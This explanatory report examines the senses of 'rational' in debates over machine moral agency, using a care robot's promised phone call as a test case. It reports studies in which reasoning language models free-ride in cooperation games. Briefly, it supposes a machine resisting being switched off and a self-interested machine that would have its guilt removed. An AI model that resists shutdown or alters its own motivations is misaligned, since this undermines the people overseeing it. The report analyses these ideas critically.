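# The meanings of "rationality" in debates about whether machines can be moral

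## Machine morality and the word "rational"

Machine ethics is the field that studies whether and how engineers can give machines moral capacities. Philosophers in the field ask what computer systems ought to do and which ones anybody ought to build, while computer scientists build prototypes to find out what kind of morality they can implement. Both groups tend to agree that a moral being has to be rational, but they disagree about what this means for machines, partly because they use the word "rational" in different senses. An economist who calls an agent rational may mean that it looks after its own interest. An AI engineer may mean that it picks actions that lead to its goal, and a philosopher who follows Immanuel Kant may mean that it can live by a law it gives itself. A machine could be rational in one of these senses and far from rational in another. So two people can disagree about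 whether machines are rational, and therefore might be moral, without disagreeing about any actual machine.

Even ordinary machines can raise moral questions. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) begins with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a ladybird and must either suck it up or go round it, and mentions attempts to fit a prototype with an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account. Care of the elderly raises harder cases, such as how insistently a care system should remind someone to drink or take medicine, and how long it should wait before informing relatives that a person has not moved for a while. In these cases, respect for the person's autonomy and privacy conflicts with concern for their health and the family's worries.

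### The promised call

The following case will serve as a test for each sense of "rational". A care robot has promised its patient that it will phone her daughter every evening, and so far it has done so. One evening it is behind on its assigned chores and would finish more of them if it skipped the call. Nobody would find out, because the patient will not ask, the daughter will assume the connection is bad, and no log of calls exists. The robot has all this information and can either make the call or skip it.

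The case doesn't specify what the robot wants, if it wants anything, or what goal its designers gave it. The senses of "rational" differ on these points, so applying any of them requires filling in the details. The case also doesn't assume that a machine can promise as a person can, which is open to doubt. It assumes only that the robot produced the words and that the patient relies on them.

### Behaving well, deciding morally, being responsible

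One can ask whether such a robot behaves as morality requires, which concerns only its actions. One can also ask whether it decides by moral considerations, so that the promise itself is part of how it chooses. A timer wired to a telephone would make the daughter's phone ring every evening without considering anything. Finally, one can ask whether the robot is a responsible moral agent, which it would make sense to blame for a missed call. Something can behave as morality requires without being responsible for anything, as the timer does, and people who are fully responsible for what they do often break promises.

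A language model's good answers in a moral test settle only the question about its behaviour. In UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service, the philosopher Joshua May distinguishes moral performance, or producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, or producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a paper in *Nature* about how to test for competence. A competent model should change its judgement of a lie if it learns that the lie covers for a surprise party, but not if it learns that today is Tuesday.

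*Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports an experiment on this kind of sensitivity. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, GPT-4o scored significantly higher than non-expert humans on four of five dimensions of moral competence when tested on standard vignettes from published datasets. The researchers then used new scenarios that mixed morally relevant features with irrelevant details and had no morally loaded wording to signal which were which, and several models did significantly worse than the humans. The writers of the standard vignettes seem to have already done the hard part by picking out what matters. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in that study, so its scores are a poor guide to today's systems. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to infer from a high score that a model can make moral decisions.

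Some accounts of machine morality leave out responsibility. Anderson and Anderson, quoted in Behdadi and Munthe's *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), hold that a machine can do the morally correct thing, and justify it by citing an acceptable principle, without the free will or intentionality (the capacity of mental states to be about things) that responsibility requires. Behdadi and Munthe point out that we ordinarily attribute a moral agent's wrong action to the agent, whereas on the Andersons' view a moral agent can do something wrong for which it can't be blamed.

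"Moral agent" is also a loose term. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) lists several things philosophers have meant by it, including competence in moral matters, having obligations, and being open to praise and blame. Semler settles on an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions, and this report uses that definition from here on. The field uses "*artificial* moral agent" more broadly, for any machine that makes moral decisions or that its builders intended to make them. An artificial moral agent therefore need not be a moral agent, which makes the label unfortunate.

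### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the Dartmouth College philosopher James Moor, gives the best-known classification of machines as ethical agents. *Ethical impact agents* have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time, and so are Qatar's robotic camel jockeys, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. For example, an aircraft's warning system alerts the pilots when the ground is near, and a cash machine pays out the right amount. *Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor has to take his example from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult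 three built-in laws before they act. *Full ethical agents*, of which normal adult humans are the standard example, can do this too and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

The question about behaviour applies to impact agents and implicit agents. The question about deciding applies to explicit agents, which Moor describes as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it. Only full agents can bear moral responsibility. If a robot of a lesser kind does harm, Moor would hold it causally responsible and repair it. He recommends that researchers aim for explicit agents, because implicit agents are not enough and full agents may never exist.

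In an earlier version of the scheme, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor concedes that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree. Misselhorn doubts that the two lowest kinds are agents at all, because whatever is good or bad about a watch or a cash machine comes from its users or designers. That seems right, but it hardly weakens the scheme, since nobody was inclined to give a watch moral praise.

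Moor's proposal for recognising an explicit agent has held up less well. Moor thought a robot would establish its competence in an area if it could justify its ethical decisions there as persuasively as a good human decision-maker. Language models can now produce persuasive justifications, but these may have nothing to do with how the system reached its verdict. May tells UAB Reporter that recent studies found many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the *New York Times*'s Ethicist column, but declines to infer competence from this.

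### Why rationality is on the list

In their survey of the debate over whether machines can be moral agents, Behdadi and Munthe describe a "standard view" on which a moral agent needs rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the agent. On the rival view, functionalism, moral agency depends on what an agent does and how it reacts. Floridi and Sanders, the leading advocates of functionalism, require that an agent interact with its environment, that it can change its own state without immediate outside influence, and that it can adapt how it changes state in response to what happens.

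The conditions on the standard list serve different purposes. The autonomy condition is meant to ensure that the act is the agent's own. Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* gives the example of someone injected with a drug that causes uncontrollable rage, who has not freely chosen what they then do. Defenders of the consciousness condition, which other philosophers reject, argue among other things that there is no point in blaming a being that cannot feel shame.

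Rationality is on the list for two reasons, which authors often treat as one. One concerns action. In Himma's example, a tree grows leaves, but growing leaves is not an act. Deborah Johnson, a leading defender of the standard view whom Behdadi and Munthe discuss, explains that all behaviour has causes, but an action is caused by the agent's own beliefs, desires and other mental states, which together make up a reason for it. Something without some rationality of this sort can behave but cannot act, so it is not an agent and therefore not a moral agent.

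The other reason concerns accountability. We do not punish people whose psychosis keeps them from understanding the moral character of what they do, and the traditional explanation is that they lack knowledge of right and wrong. Himma breaks this knowledge into four abilities: having moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible"; grasping at least the basic principles, such as that it is wrong to intentionally harm people who have done nothing to warrant it; recognizing the facts that make a principle relevant; and applying the principle correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to a person.

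These demands are very different. Behdadi and Munthe think that some programs could already meet the demand about action, each within its own domain: stock-trading programs, clinical decision systems and AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat some of the best human players at the board game Go. None of them understands that it is wrong to set fire to a person. Someone who says that moral agency requires rationality may mean either demand, and whether a Go program meets the requirement depends on which one they mean.

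### Stenseke's eight senses

Two meanings are in fact a conservative count. Stenseke (2022), in *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines*, a paper about how philosophers and engineers talk past each other, lists eight:

1. In game theory and economics, a rational agent maximises its own interest.
2. In AI development, rationality is goal-directed behaviour, the choice of actions because they bring about a given goal.
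3. Rationality can be a matter of following reason, for instance of having reasons for what one does and believes.
4. It can consist in understanding the intentions and desires of others, a sense for which Stenseke cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett.
5. In the tradition of Aristotle's "rational animal", it is a set of higher mental abilities for inquiry and conscious deliberation.
6. "Empathic rationality" is rationality capable of moral imagination and of reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts principles and judgements about cases to each other until they cohere.
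7. For David Hume, the eighteenth-century empiricist, reason is the slave of the passions and works in the service of desire.
8. For Kant, to be rational is to act according to the law of the autonomous will.

Stenseke describes each sense in a phrase, usually with a citation, but does not define it exactly. The senses also differ in type. Self-interest and goal-directedness are assumptions that whole disciplines build into their models, understanding others and deliberating are abilities, and Hume and Kant offer rival theories of what reason can do. One agent could be rational in several of these senses at once. This report discusses six of the eight in full below: self-interest, goal-directedness, following reasons, Hume's view, Kant's view and empathic rationality. It covers understanding others under empathic rationality, and deliberation under following reasons.

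Stenseke also provides a table of questions for research teams to ask one another, which reduces the senses of rationality to four. The table lists "Hobbesian empiricism" where the body of the paper has "Humean". This is presumably a slip, since Thomas Hobbes is usually associated with self-interest. The word "autonomy" is ambiguous in a similar way. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it gets from A to B without human control, but it does not set its own goal or follow rules of its own making, as a Kantian would require.

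### Some distinctions

In each of these senses, "rational" has two opposites. A digestive process is *arational* because standards of rationality don't apply to it. A person who believes both that it will rain tomorrow and that it will not is *irrational* because those standards apply and the person fails to meet them. "Rational" can therefore mean either having the capacity to reason or meeting the standards for reasoning well. Aristotle's phrase refers to the capacity, so examples of human irrationality don't refute it. Similarly, "machines are not rational" can mean either that machines do not reason at all or that they do reason, but badly.

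"Rational" can also describe either beliefs or actions. Roughly, a belief is rational if the evidence supports it. Depending on the theory, an action is rational if there is good reason to perform it or if it suits the agent's ends. The care robot's belief that nobody would find out about a missed call may be very well supported, but whether it would be rational to skip the call is a separate question.

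The distinction between instrumental and substantive rationality causes the most difficulty in machine ethics. Instrumental rationality is taking effective means to one's ends, without judging the ends. Substantive rationality also covers which ends are worth having. The economist Amartya Sen imagines a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife, and an adviser who recommends a sharper one. The advice is faultless in instrumental terms. Anyone who thinks the adviser has missed something about the man's *rationality*, and not just about his welfare, is using the substantive notion. The sociologist Max Weber drew a related distinction between instrumentally rational action, which people take as a means to calculated ends, and value-rational action, which they take because they consciously believe in its own worth, whatever its prospects of success.

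The claim that morality requires rationality also depends on what "requires" means. A condition is *necessary* for moral agency if nothing can be a moral agent without it, and *sufficient* if anything that has it is a moral agent. On the standard view, rationality is necessary but not sufficient, since otherwise the other conditions would be redundant. Himma reports the general opinion that free choice and knowledge of right and wrong are each necessary and are sufficient together. If rationality is necessary, a machine that lacks it is not a moral agent, but a machine that has it may or may not be one. Someone who wants to conclude that a machine is a moral agent needs a sufficient condition, and it is a far stronger claim that rationality, in any of the eight senses, is sufficient.

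## Rationality as maximising one's own interest

Stenseke's entry for game theory and economics describes a rational agent as one that maximises its own interest. Economists often use "rational" this way, but they also use it for something much weaker. Rachels (2009), in *On Three Alleged Theories of Rational Behavior*, quotes Amartya Sen's remark that mainline economic theory has two main ways of defining rational behaviour, as internal consistency of choice and as the maximisation of self-interest. Someone who always gives every spare penny to famine relief is consistent without being self-interested. So when an economist shows that a machine is rational, whether it follows that the machine is selfish depends on which definition the economist is using.

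### Consistent preference

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of consistency in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They imagined an agent choosing between gambles, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The agent's preferences are consistent if they obey four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
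- *Transitivity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it ranks level with getting B for certain.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it still does so when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such an agent chooses as though it had given every outcome a numerical utility *u* and always took the gamble with the highest expected utility. A gamble's expected utility, U = Σ p·u, is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability *p*.

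Utilities can be derived from the care robot's preferences. Suppose it most prefers an evening on which it makes the call and finishes its chores, and least prefers one on which it finishes the chores but makes no call. An evening with the call made and some chores undone falls in between. The best evening is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, the robot is indifferent between the middle evening and some gamble between the best and the worst. If that gamble has a 90% chance of the best evening, the middle evening has a utility of 0.9. Suppose the robot can either call first, which leaves some chores undone, or do the chores first, which leaves a 70% chance of still reaching the daughter. Calling first has an expected utility of 0.9, and doing the chores first has 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the robot calls first.

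A robot that prefers finishing its chores to keeping a promise can obey the axioms of expected utility theory just as well as one with the opposite preference. Utility represents what an agent prefers and how much risk it would take to get it. The axioms don't refer to anybody's welfare, so even an agent that cared only about the number of red cars in Belgium could have consistent preferences.

The axioms still constrain how an agent's preferences fit together, though they don't specify what the agent should want. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. Many people also break the independence axiom when they choose between lotteries, as the French economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s.

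### Adding self-interest

Consistency implies selfishness only if an agent's utility is assumed to depend only on its own payoff. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, traces this assumption to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. But Edgeworth defended the principle only for war and contract, and thought his contemporaries were mostly "impure" egoists with some utilitarianism mixed in.

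The prisoner's dilemma, the most famous example in game theory, shows how much depends on the assumption. You and another player each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. The table lists the winnings in euros, yours first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose you care only about your own euros. Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. Defection therefore *dominates*, meaning that it is better for you whatever the other player does. The other player can reason in the same way, so two self-interested players win 1 euro each when they could have won 3 each by cooperating.

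If the euro payoffs stay the same but each player now values the sum of both winnings, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each of them, mutual defection is worth 2, and the two mixed outcomes are worth 5. Cooperation now dominates, because it gives you 6 instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the other player defects. The players are as consistent as before and reason in the same way, but they want something different.

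Cooperating can be rational even if the players care less about each other than about themselves. Suppose each player values the other's euro at some fraction *w* of their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better once *w* exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so cooperating is better once *w* exceeds 1/4. Cooperation therefore dominates above 2/3 and defection below 1/4. In between, a player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. With these payoffs, "a rational agent defects" is true only if the agent cares little enough about the other player, and the theory of rational choice doesn't determine how much it should care.

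### Sen's objection

Some economists define utility in a way that makes everyone self-interested. If you choose *x* when you could have had *y*, they say you have "revealed" a preference for *x*, and they define your utility as a number that represents such preferences. Sen writes that with these definitions you can hardly escape maximising your own utility, except by being inconsistent, whether you are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. He calls this "definitional egoism" and points out that Joseph Butler was already arguing against the idea in his sermons of 1726.

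A single ranking is used for too many purposes. It is supposed to represent a person's interests and welfare, sum up what the person thinks ought to happen, and describe what the person actually does. Sen says that someone with no use for these distinctions, the rational fool of his title, "must be a bit of a fool".

*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) discusses Sen's distinction between two ways in which concern for others can affect a choice. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is *sympathy*. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is *commitment*. Sen considers action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, since other people's pleasure pleases you and their pain pains you. An economist can fit sympathy into a theory of self-interest fairly easily. Commitment is harder to fit in, because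 people who act from it may not choose what is best for them.

Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason that moves the agent, not in whether the agent expects to benefit. You may expect to feel better after helping someone without helping *in order* to feel better. This seems right, and Sen allows that an act of commitment may also be the best thing for the agent, provided that the agent would have done it even if it weren't. This test is hard to apply, since we often don't know what we would have done in other circumstances, but it is the right sort of test for a machine too. We can learn little from one phone call about why the robot made it. We would learn more by changing what the robot stands to gain and seeing whether it still calls.

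### Binmore's reply

The game theorist Ken Binmore is the best-known defender of revealed preference against this kind of criticism. Lehtinen (2011) quotes him at length in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. On Binmore's account, it is nonsense to say that Adam defects because defecting has a higher payoff. We first learn that Adam would defect if he knew that Eve was going to cooperate, and we then assign that outcome a higher payoff to record this. Payoffs describe what a player would choose, for whatever reason. If Adam cares about Eve, or feels bound by a promise to her, the payoffs should already reflect this. Binmore therefore thinks that a theorist should include what Sen calls sympathy and commitment in the payoffs when setting up the game.

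It follows that players who value the sum of both winnings are playing a different game from the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 6, 5, 5 and 2, even though the euros are the same. It also follows that no rational player cooperates in a real prisoner's dilemma, because if a rational player would cooperate, the theorist has written down the wrong payoffs.

This answers the charge that game theory assumes selfishness. But if the payoffs must already reflect everything that moves the players, nobody can tell from a table of euros or points what a rational agent would do without first finding out what the agent wants. A proof that rational players defect in the prisoner's dilemma then has no bearing on whether a machine will keep its promises, unless we already know that the machine doesn't care about keeping them.

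Lehtinen accepts that defection follows from the payoffs but denies that the payoffs can be revealed preferences. A player never gets to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, for example, because each controls only half of the outcome. Players' choices in a game therefore can't define their preferences over all its possible outcomes. Lehtinen would treat the payoffs as representing preferences that the players have independently of their choices in the game. This account doesn't assume that players are selfish.

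One can consistently hold that rationality doesn't require selfishness and that people are mostly selfish. On whether people are in fact selfish, Binmore is closer to Edgeworth than his defence of the theory might suggest. *Ken Binmore* (Andreozzi, 2022) discusses Binmore's claim that other researchers have vastly exaggerated the experimental evidence for social preferences.

Counting commitment as part of the payoffs leaves out the reason for a choice. One care robot might phone the daughter because the thought of her waiting distresses it, and another because it promised to. A theorist could give them the same utilities, and they might make the same choices in every situation that anyone has tried. Those utilities are good enough for predicting phone calls, but not for finding out whether a robot decides by moral considerations, because that depends on its reason for calling.

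Sen saw little merit in debating the "proper" definition of rationality, and thought the real issue was whether people pursue self-interest in every act. Rachels goes further and recommends that philosophers stop calling behaviour rational just because it serves the agent's interest. This would be an improvement, because "prudent" already describes such behaviour and few people would think that a machine has to be prudent before it can be moral.

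### Language models in social dilemmas

In an experiment published in 2012 by David Rand and colleagues, people who decided faster in a game of this kind contributed more. Rand's team concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they reflect, though others still dispute this interpretation. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used similar games to test whether the same is true of language models.

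Their main test was a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for larger groups. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pool, which is doubled and shared equally. A player who contributes gets only 50 points back from that contribution, so keeping the points always leaves that player 50 points better off. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if they all keep theirs. When simply asked to choose, OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it reason in five or six steps first, its contributions fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it contributed in only a third of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

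Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models from the same companies, which work through a problem at length before answering. Besides the public goods game, they used a prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which a player with 100 points decides how many to give to a partner who has none. In each cell below, the first figure is for the ordinary model and the second is for the reasoning model.

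| Models | Dictator game: average share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated in 100 trials | Public goods game: contributed in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash / Flash-Thinking | 47% / 30% | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 49% / 28% | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41% / 32% | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

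Every reasoning model gave less than its non-reasoning counterpart in every game, but "greed" is not a good description of what they did. A player who wanted only points would give nothing in the dictator game, and all four reasoning models gave away more than a quarter on average. In another game, o1 could give up 6 points to take 30 away from a stranger who had stolen from a third player. A purely self-interested player would never do this, but o1 did it in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. The effect of reasoning on cooperation also varied greatly between models. Extended thinking made very little difference to how often Claude cooperated, for example. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma even though it is not a reasoning model.

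DeepSeek-V3 gave away half its points in the dictator game but almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. These results may be consistent. Giving half in the dictator game leaves both players equal, whereas a cooperator in this prisoner's dilemma risks ending up with nothing while the partner has 300. Both choices could come from an agent that is neither selfish nor especially generous, but dislikes having less than others and expects little from strangers.

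The effects were larger in repeated play. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average over ten rounds, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players, but its presence lowered their contributions, and everyone earned less than in a group without it.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer and more complicated game. Seven copies of the same model played fifteen rounds with 20 tokens each per round. In each round, a copy joined either a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another or a group without sanctions. It then decided how much to contribute to its group's pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members divided it equally. With all seven in one group, a copy got back only about 0.23 of each token it contributed. Even so, full cooperation would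 earn each copy 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if none contributed.

The ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Llama-3.3-70B contributed the most, slightly more than the 18.3 tokens that human subjects averaged in the experiment on which the researchers based their design. The reasoning models contributed less. o1-mini averaged only 5.4 tokens and contributed five or fewer in 69% of cases. It earned 597 tokens over the whole game, about what it would have earned if no copy had contributed anything.

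The results for o3-mini fit badly with the paper's title. The researchers tested the model at three levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The highest level had only one run, in which behaviour varied widely, so this proves little, but it is a reason to doubt that more reasoning always means less cooperation. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the figures are better evidence about how such experiments work than about what today's models would do.

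### Where the selfish premise comes from

Neither study told the models to win as many points as possible, yet some of them reasoned as if they had that aim. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback explains the generosity of the ordinary models, and that reasoning techniques may carry over a competitive outlook from programs for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The poker suggestion is speculative. A simpler explanation is that textbooks usually solve these games by assuming self-interest, and a model that works through the problem at length ends up working through the textbook solution. This fits the finding by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that models whose cooperation collapsed were much more likely to appeal to the Nash equilibrium, the textbook term for an outcome in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

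In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o broke the problem into five steps, starting with clarifying the objective and finishing with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. The prompt contained no objective, so the model had to supply one. The selfishness came from that premise, and the reasoning may have been faultless. If the model had taken the total number of points as its objective instead, equally careful reasoning would have led it to contribute.

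The prompts were also not entirely neutral. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal, but their prompts gave each player its running total and past payoffs, and the sample history included its rank. A person who saw a score and a ranking would probably conclude that the point was to score highly. The researchers also tried a prompt in the form of a story on Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and Llama still tended to cooperate and o1-mini to defect. This makes it unlikely that the wording alone explains the difference between the models, but it doesn't show what goal either model had.

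In the published examples of the models' explanations, the free-rider and the cooperator both appeal to self-interest but disagree about how to serve it. The free-rider, o1-mini, wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The cooperator, Llama, wrote that contributing everything would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff".

### What a model's own interest could be

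When economists run these games with people, they usually pay them according to how many points they win. A language model's points are only numbers in a prompt, which it can't spend or keep after the conversation ends. A model that keeps its 100 points is at most playing the part of someone who gains by doing so. Similarly, people who bankrupt their opponents at Monopoly aren't necessarily greedy, because they are pursuing the aim set by the rules. A performance measure can define success for a machine without being good for it, and in the same way, points in a prompt can show what a model treats as the aim of a game without measuring self-interest, which is the agent's own advantage.

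A model's advantage might also be the reward signal that developers use to adjust it during training. But a signal that shapes a thing's behaviour isn't automatically good for that thing, and there may be no such signal in ordinary use after training. Another candidate is continued operation. But a machine might resist being switched off only because it can't finish its tasks when it is off, and then staying on helps with the tasks without benefiting the machine. If a model is conscious and can suffer, it has interests in the ordinary sense, but testing it on prisoner's dilemmas can't establish whether it is conscious or can suffer. One could also stipulate that a model's advantage is whatever it prefers. This is Sen's definitional egoism again, and it would count a model that preferred to give everything away as self-interested.

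It is also unclear who the *self* is. The seven players in each of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' groups were copies of one model, as were the four o1s in each of Li and Shirado's groups. If the model as a whole had an interest in tokens, contributing nothing would be a foolish way to pursue it, since each copy would be free-riding on itself. The players had no information that they were playing against copies, so this doesn't count against how they played. But "selfish" describes their behaviour only if each copy in each game is a separate self with its own advantage, which is hard to believe of something that exists for fifteen rounds.

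### Self-interest and the promised call

The four axioms of consistent preference do not determine whether a robot should make the promised call. It should phone if it ranks keeping the promise above finishing its chores, but the opposite ranking can also satisfy all four axioms, and a robot with that ranking should not phone.

When rationality means maximising one's own interest, skipping the call can be rational or irrational only if some things are good or bad for the robot. Otherwise the robot is arational, like the digestive process. If finishing chores is good for the robot, perhaps because its makers have somehow built it to enjoy them, then it should skip the call. People's usual selfish reasons for keeping promises are that they might otherwise get caught, lose their good name or be refused a favour later. These reasons don't apply here, because in this case nobody will find out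 about the broken promise.

Sympathy could change the result. If the thought of the daughter waiting by the phone distressed the robot enough, calling her might serve its interests better. But a software update that removed the distress would serve them just as well as the call, and would leave the robot free to do the chores. A robot that acted from commitment would have no use for the update, because distress was never its reason for calling.

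Maximising one's own interest is a poor candidate for the rationality that moral agency is supposed to require. Someone who keeps a promise to their own disadvantage, when nobody would know if they broke it, does not show that they lack something moral agents need. The strongest case for self-interest comes from philosophers such as David Gauthier, who argue that a self-interested agent would do well to become the kind of agent that keeps such promises.

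## Whether self-interest can lead to moral conduct

If self-interest were enough to make an agent act morally, engineers could build a moral machine without making it care about anyone, as long as it understood its own advantage well enough. The philosopher Gregory Kavka used the name "Reconciliation Project" for attempts to show that acting morally is always prudent, or at least never imprudent. Such attempts go back to Plato, and Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known modern one. Margaret Moore describes its starting point as a rational agent who is self-interested and "non-tuist", meaning that it takes no interest in the interests of those it deals with. Gauthier hoped to derive principles of justice from the choices of such agents, without any moral premises.

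### Hobbes's Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes uses a character called the Foole to present the case against basing moral conduct on self-interest. The Foole admits that people make covenants and that others may call it unjust to break them. But he thinks each person is responsible for their own preservation and contentment, so it isn't unreasonable for them to break a covenant when doing so benefits them. The hardest case is when the other party has already done their part, because the Foole then has nothing more to gain from them.

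This reasoning can hurt people who would never follow it themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes David Hume's example of two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs the other's help. The second farmer would have to help first, but he expects no help in return once his neighbour's corn is in. So he stays at home, and both lose their harvests, even if the neighbour would have returned the help.

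Hobbes replies that an act is unreasonable if it foreseeably tends to the agent's destruction, even if luck saves the agent. Nobody can survive alone in a state of war, and no group formed for common defence would knowingly admit a person who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. He could join or stay only through the others' mistakes, which he can't reasonably count on.

Hobbes's argument works well against a Foole who is likely to get caught, or who would die if he were, but less well against one who keeps quiet. Hobbes writes as if anyone who breaks a covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, but someone who breaks one secretly makes no such declaration. The stakes also matter, because a small risk of death outweighs most gains, while a small risk of losing a favour doesn't.

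### Repeated play

Game theorists have made Hobbes's reply more precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes the economist Robert Sugden's strategy of cooperating with innocent partners and defecting against guilty ones, meaning those who have defected against an innocent partner. Suppose everybody else follows this strategy in a series of prisoner's dilemmas. A player gets 1 for exploiting a partner, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection, and 0 for being exploited.

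A player who cheats an innocent partner gets 1 instead of 2/3, an immediate gain of 1/3. If the others find out, the cheat gets 1/3 instead of 2/3 in every later round, a loss of 1/3 each time. So if *n* is the number of further rounds the player can expect and *d* is the chance that the others find out, a selfish player does better by being honest when d × n is greater than 1. With nine more rounds expected, honesty is the better choice if the chance of detection is above one in nine, but if there is no chance of detection, cheating is better however many rounds remain.

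The players must also not know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in it, which would leave them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Even when the end is uncertain, cooperation is only one stable outcome. Another is a community in which everyone always breaks their promises, because nobody gains by being the only one to keep them. Repeated play therefore shows only that selfish agents can sustain a practice of keeping promises.

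Other philosophers have looked for a harm that wrongdoers suffer even if they aren't caught. Plato held that injustice corrupts the soul, and Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, pointed to the pain of a bad conscience. A player who would suffer enough from guilt has a selfish reason to be honest. But a selfish machine that could feel guilt would have at least as much reason to have the feeling removed as to be honest, and the same is true of the care robot's distress at the thought of the daughter waiting.

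### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier keeps the payoffs as they are and revises the theory of rational choice. A *straightforward maximiser* always chooses whatever has the highest expected utility at the time. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, provided that it does better this way than if nobody cooperated, and defects against everyone else. It cooperates with such partners even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and even after they have done their part. Binmore would say that a player who does this must have different payoffs from the ones in the table. Gauthier thinks that the payoffs may be correct and that the player is still rational, because it is better off being this sort of agent.

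Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that the argument is simplest if everyone can see what sort of agent everyone else is. Everyone then defects against a straightforward maximiser, so it gets 1/3. A constrained maximiser gets 2/3 from other constrained maximisers and 1/3 from the rest. If half the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser averages 1/2.

Real people are harder to read. Gauthier calls them "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly. As Koons (1994) puts the premise, others are more likely to take me for a constrained maximiser if I really am one. How much more likely they have to be depends on three quantities:

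- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Otherwise they both defect.
- *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one manages to exploit it. Otherwise they both defect.

A constrained maximiser meets one of its own sort with probability r and a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r. Its expected payoff is

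r[2p/3 + (1 − p)/3] + (1 − r)[0 × q + (1 − q)/3] = 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains only from the constrained ones it manages to fool, so its expected payoff is

r[q + (1 − q)/3] + (1 − r)/3 = 1/3 + 2rq/3.

Constraint pays when the first payoff is larger, which means that rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. Dividing by rq gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed |
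|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 2.1 |
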